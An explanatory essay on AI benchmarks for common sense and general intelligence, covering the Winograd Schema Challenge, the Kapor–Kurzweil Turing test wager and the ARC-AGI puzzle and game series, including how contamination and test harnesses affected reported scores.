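OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, the subject of the Halo pilot, including the written answers. GPT-4 did this without anyone translating a chemistry textbook into logic for it. Allen and Greaves had expected AI to need a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but Allen's institute then passed its exam with a method that did not depend on such an understanding.

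### Sentences that seemed to need common sense

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense in 2011, and described it more fully with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and demonstrators to work out who "they" are.

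The paired sentences stop many tricks from working. A program that always chooses the nearest noun, for instance, gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 per cent. People score about 95 per cent. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve by noticing which words usually occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast".

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that six programs entered the only contest, held in 2016, which used 60 similar questions about pronouns, taken mostly from books. The best program got 58 per cent. Most of the others contained hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences, 57.1 per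 cent, to 2018. In May 2019 a pre-trained language model reached 72.5 per cent, and by November another, RoBERTa, had reached 90.1 per cent after extra training on about 44,000 similar sentences that people were paid to write.

Critics objected that the models had exploited flaws in the test. In 37 of the 273 standard sentences, words that often occur together do give the answer away. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs more often than trees. However, a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only

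(37 + 118) / 273 ≈ 57 per cent.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues had two more serious complaints. The sentences had been online for years, so models may have seen them in training, and the usual scoring did not require a model to get both sentences of a pair right. When they corrected for such problems, scores fell substantially. But their analysis covered models trained specially for the task, and GPT-3 scored about 88 per cent in 2020 with no such training. OpenAI found that up to 45 per cent of the sentences might have been in GPT-3's training text, but GPT-3 scored only 2.6 points lower on the others.

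Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to design the test, concluded with Kocijan and colleagues that it had not adequately tested common sense. They said it had been a mistake to assume that, because people need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would too. This does not look like an excuse for losing, because others had raised doubts about the test beforehand. Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for these sentences without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher asked the designers in 2012 whether a machine that passed would convince them it was intelligent. The result refuted their prediction about what the test required, but it is weaker evidence that the models had common sense in general.

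### Kapor's bet with Kurzweil

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He argued that people's understanding depends on having bodies and emotions, and that a machine could not pick up that understanding from text. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner has named.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the wager. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as the median ranks of two of the three people.

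Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test is still open. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long series of dubious claims. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test in time.

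In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had human judges chat with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used internet slang, judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Without these instructions, they chose it 36 per cent of the time.

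This does not settle the bet, mainly because the conversations lasted only five minutes. Small risks add up in a long interview, as errors do in a long task. If a program has a 5 per cent chance of giving itself away in any five-minute stretch, it will get through all 24 stretches of a two-hour interview only

0.95^24 ≈ 29 per cent

of the time. The judges were also students and paid volunteers rather than people appointed by a committee, and they compared the program with one person instead of three. The study does show that a program can beat people at casual conversation, which Kapor's argument about bodies and emotions would not lead anyone to expect.

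### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first of his ARC puzzles in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it already has. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule and the official test puzzles are secret, so memorising old ones should be little help.

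The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by trying out combinations of operations that programmers had written. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet later set up with Mike Knoop, reports that the best contest score was 30 per cent in 2023 and 53 per cent in 2024. The gain in 2024 came from test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on each puzzle's own examples before answering.

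On this first version, ARC-AGI-1, outsiders can roughly separate what different methods contributed. Larger models alone did little. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o, trained with far more computing, scored about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 per cent. Extra search at answer time therefore added about 12 points. Most of the 70-point gain over GPT-4o came from the new training and the long reasoning it made possible. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public puzzles, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

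ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. At launch, ordinary language models scored 0 per cent and the best reasoning models only a few per cent. By the end of the year, ARC Prize reported that the top contest entry, a small model (4 billion weights) trained on artificial puzzles, had scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. The company Poetiq wrote a program that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, which raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent but made it more than 30 times as expensive to run. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90 per cent, according to Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

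Some of this progress may be a subtler form of memorisation. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize team says it believes this has happened with both sets of puzzles, deliberately or not. As evidence, the paper cites a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the codes.

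### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. The 135 games have several levels each, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two out of ten members of the public completed at the first attempt. A player's score depends on how few actions it takes. For each completed level it is

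(*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person took and *a* is the number the AI took. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 per cent for that level. There is a cap on the reward for beating people, and later levels count for more.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score at launch, 0.37 per cent. ARC Prize revised the scores in April, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent.

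A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. With this harness, on games that ARC Prize keeps from the public, leading models scored:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
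| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the harness for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. In long games it also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, the model's score on the public games, which are easier, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

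ARC Prize has since added a Provider Adapter harness, which lets a company's model use that company's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 99.9 per cent with this harness. News reports widely compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the two figures come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

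Better memory therefore raised Astra's score by about 37 points. How much extra reasoning at answer time helped depended on the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning off and 62.7 at the maximum setting, but its lowest score, 17.5, came at the low setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. Memory cannot explain most of the gap between the two OpenAI models, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with similar memory features on easier games. The rest must come from changes to the model itself. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that outsiders know too little about how Astra works to tell how much of the improvement is due to a larger network and how much to more reinforcement learning.

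Some harnesses are written for particular games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that such scores mostly measure the programmer's intelligence. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, and it lets the model remember what it was just thinking, as people do. It is a fair measure of what Astra can do, while the Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models.

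Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent using the Strands harness. This was presumably on the public games, since outside developers do not have the others. ARC Prize discounts all scores on the public games, and has released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying people's moves.

### How Chollet read the results

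When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise came within six months. ARC Prize's article on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a step change but says ARC Prize is not claiming that it is AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in the real world. ARC Prize had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

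According to the article, ARC Prize was wrong to predict that AI would need many more actions than people even when it finished a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra's success also counts against a claim in *ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet co-wrote. The paper argued that AI models reason well only in fields their training covered well and where a program can check their answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowing the field. Astra had never seen the secret games. The claim could still be true if OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games, which outsiders cannot check.

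Astra kept notes in a compact code it had made up, recording where objects were and what each control did. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this vindication. He was partly right, because Astra did use symbols. But he had wanted engineers to build symbolic models into AI, and as far as outsiders know, Astra learned to write this way in training.

Chollet gave a more general standard when o3 did well in 2024. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, how long each test lasts is evidence of how close AI is to AGI. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the Provider Adapter counts. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations. Ordinary people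 would find those tasks hard too, so failing them would not show that an AI falls short of Chollet's standard.
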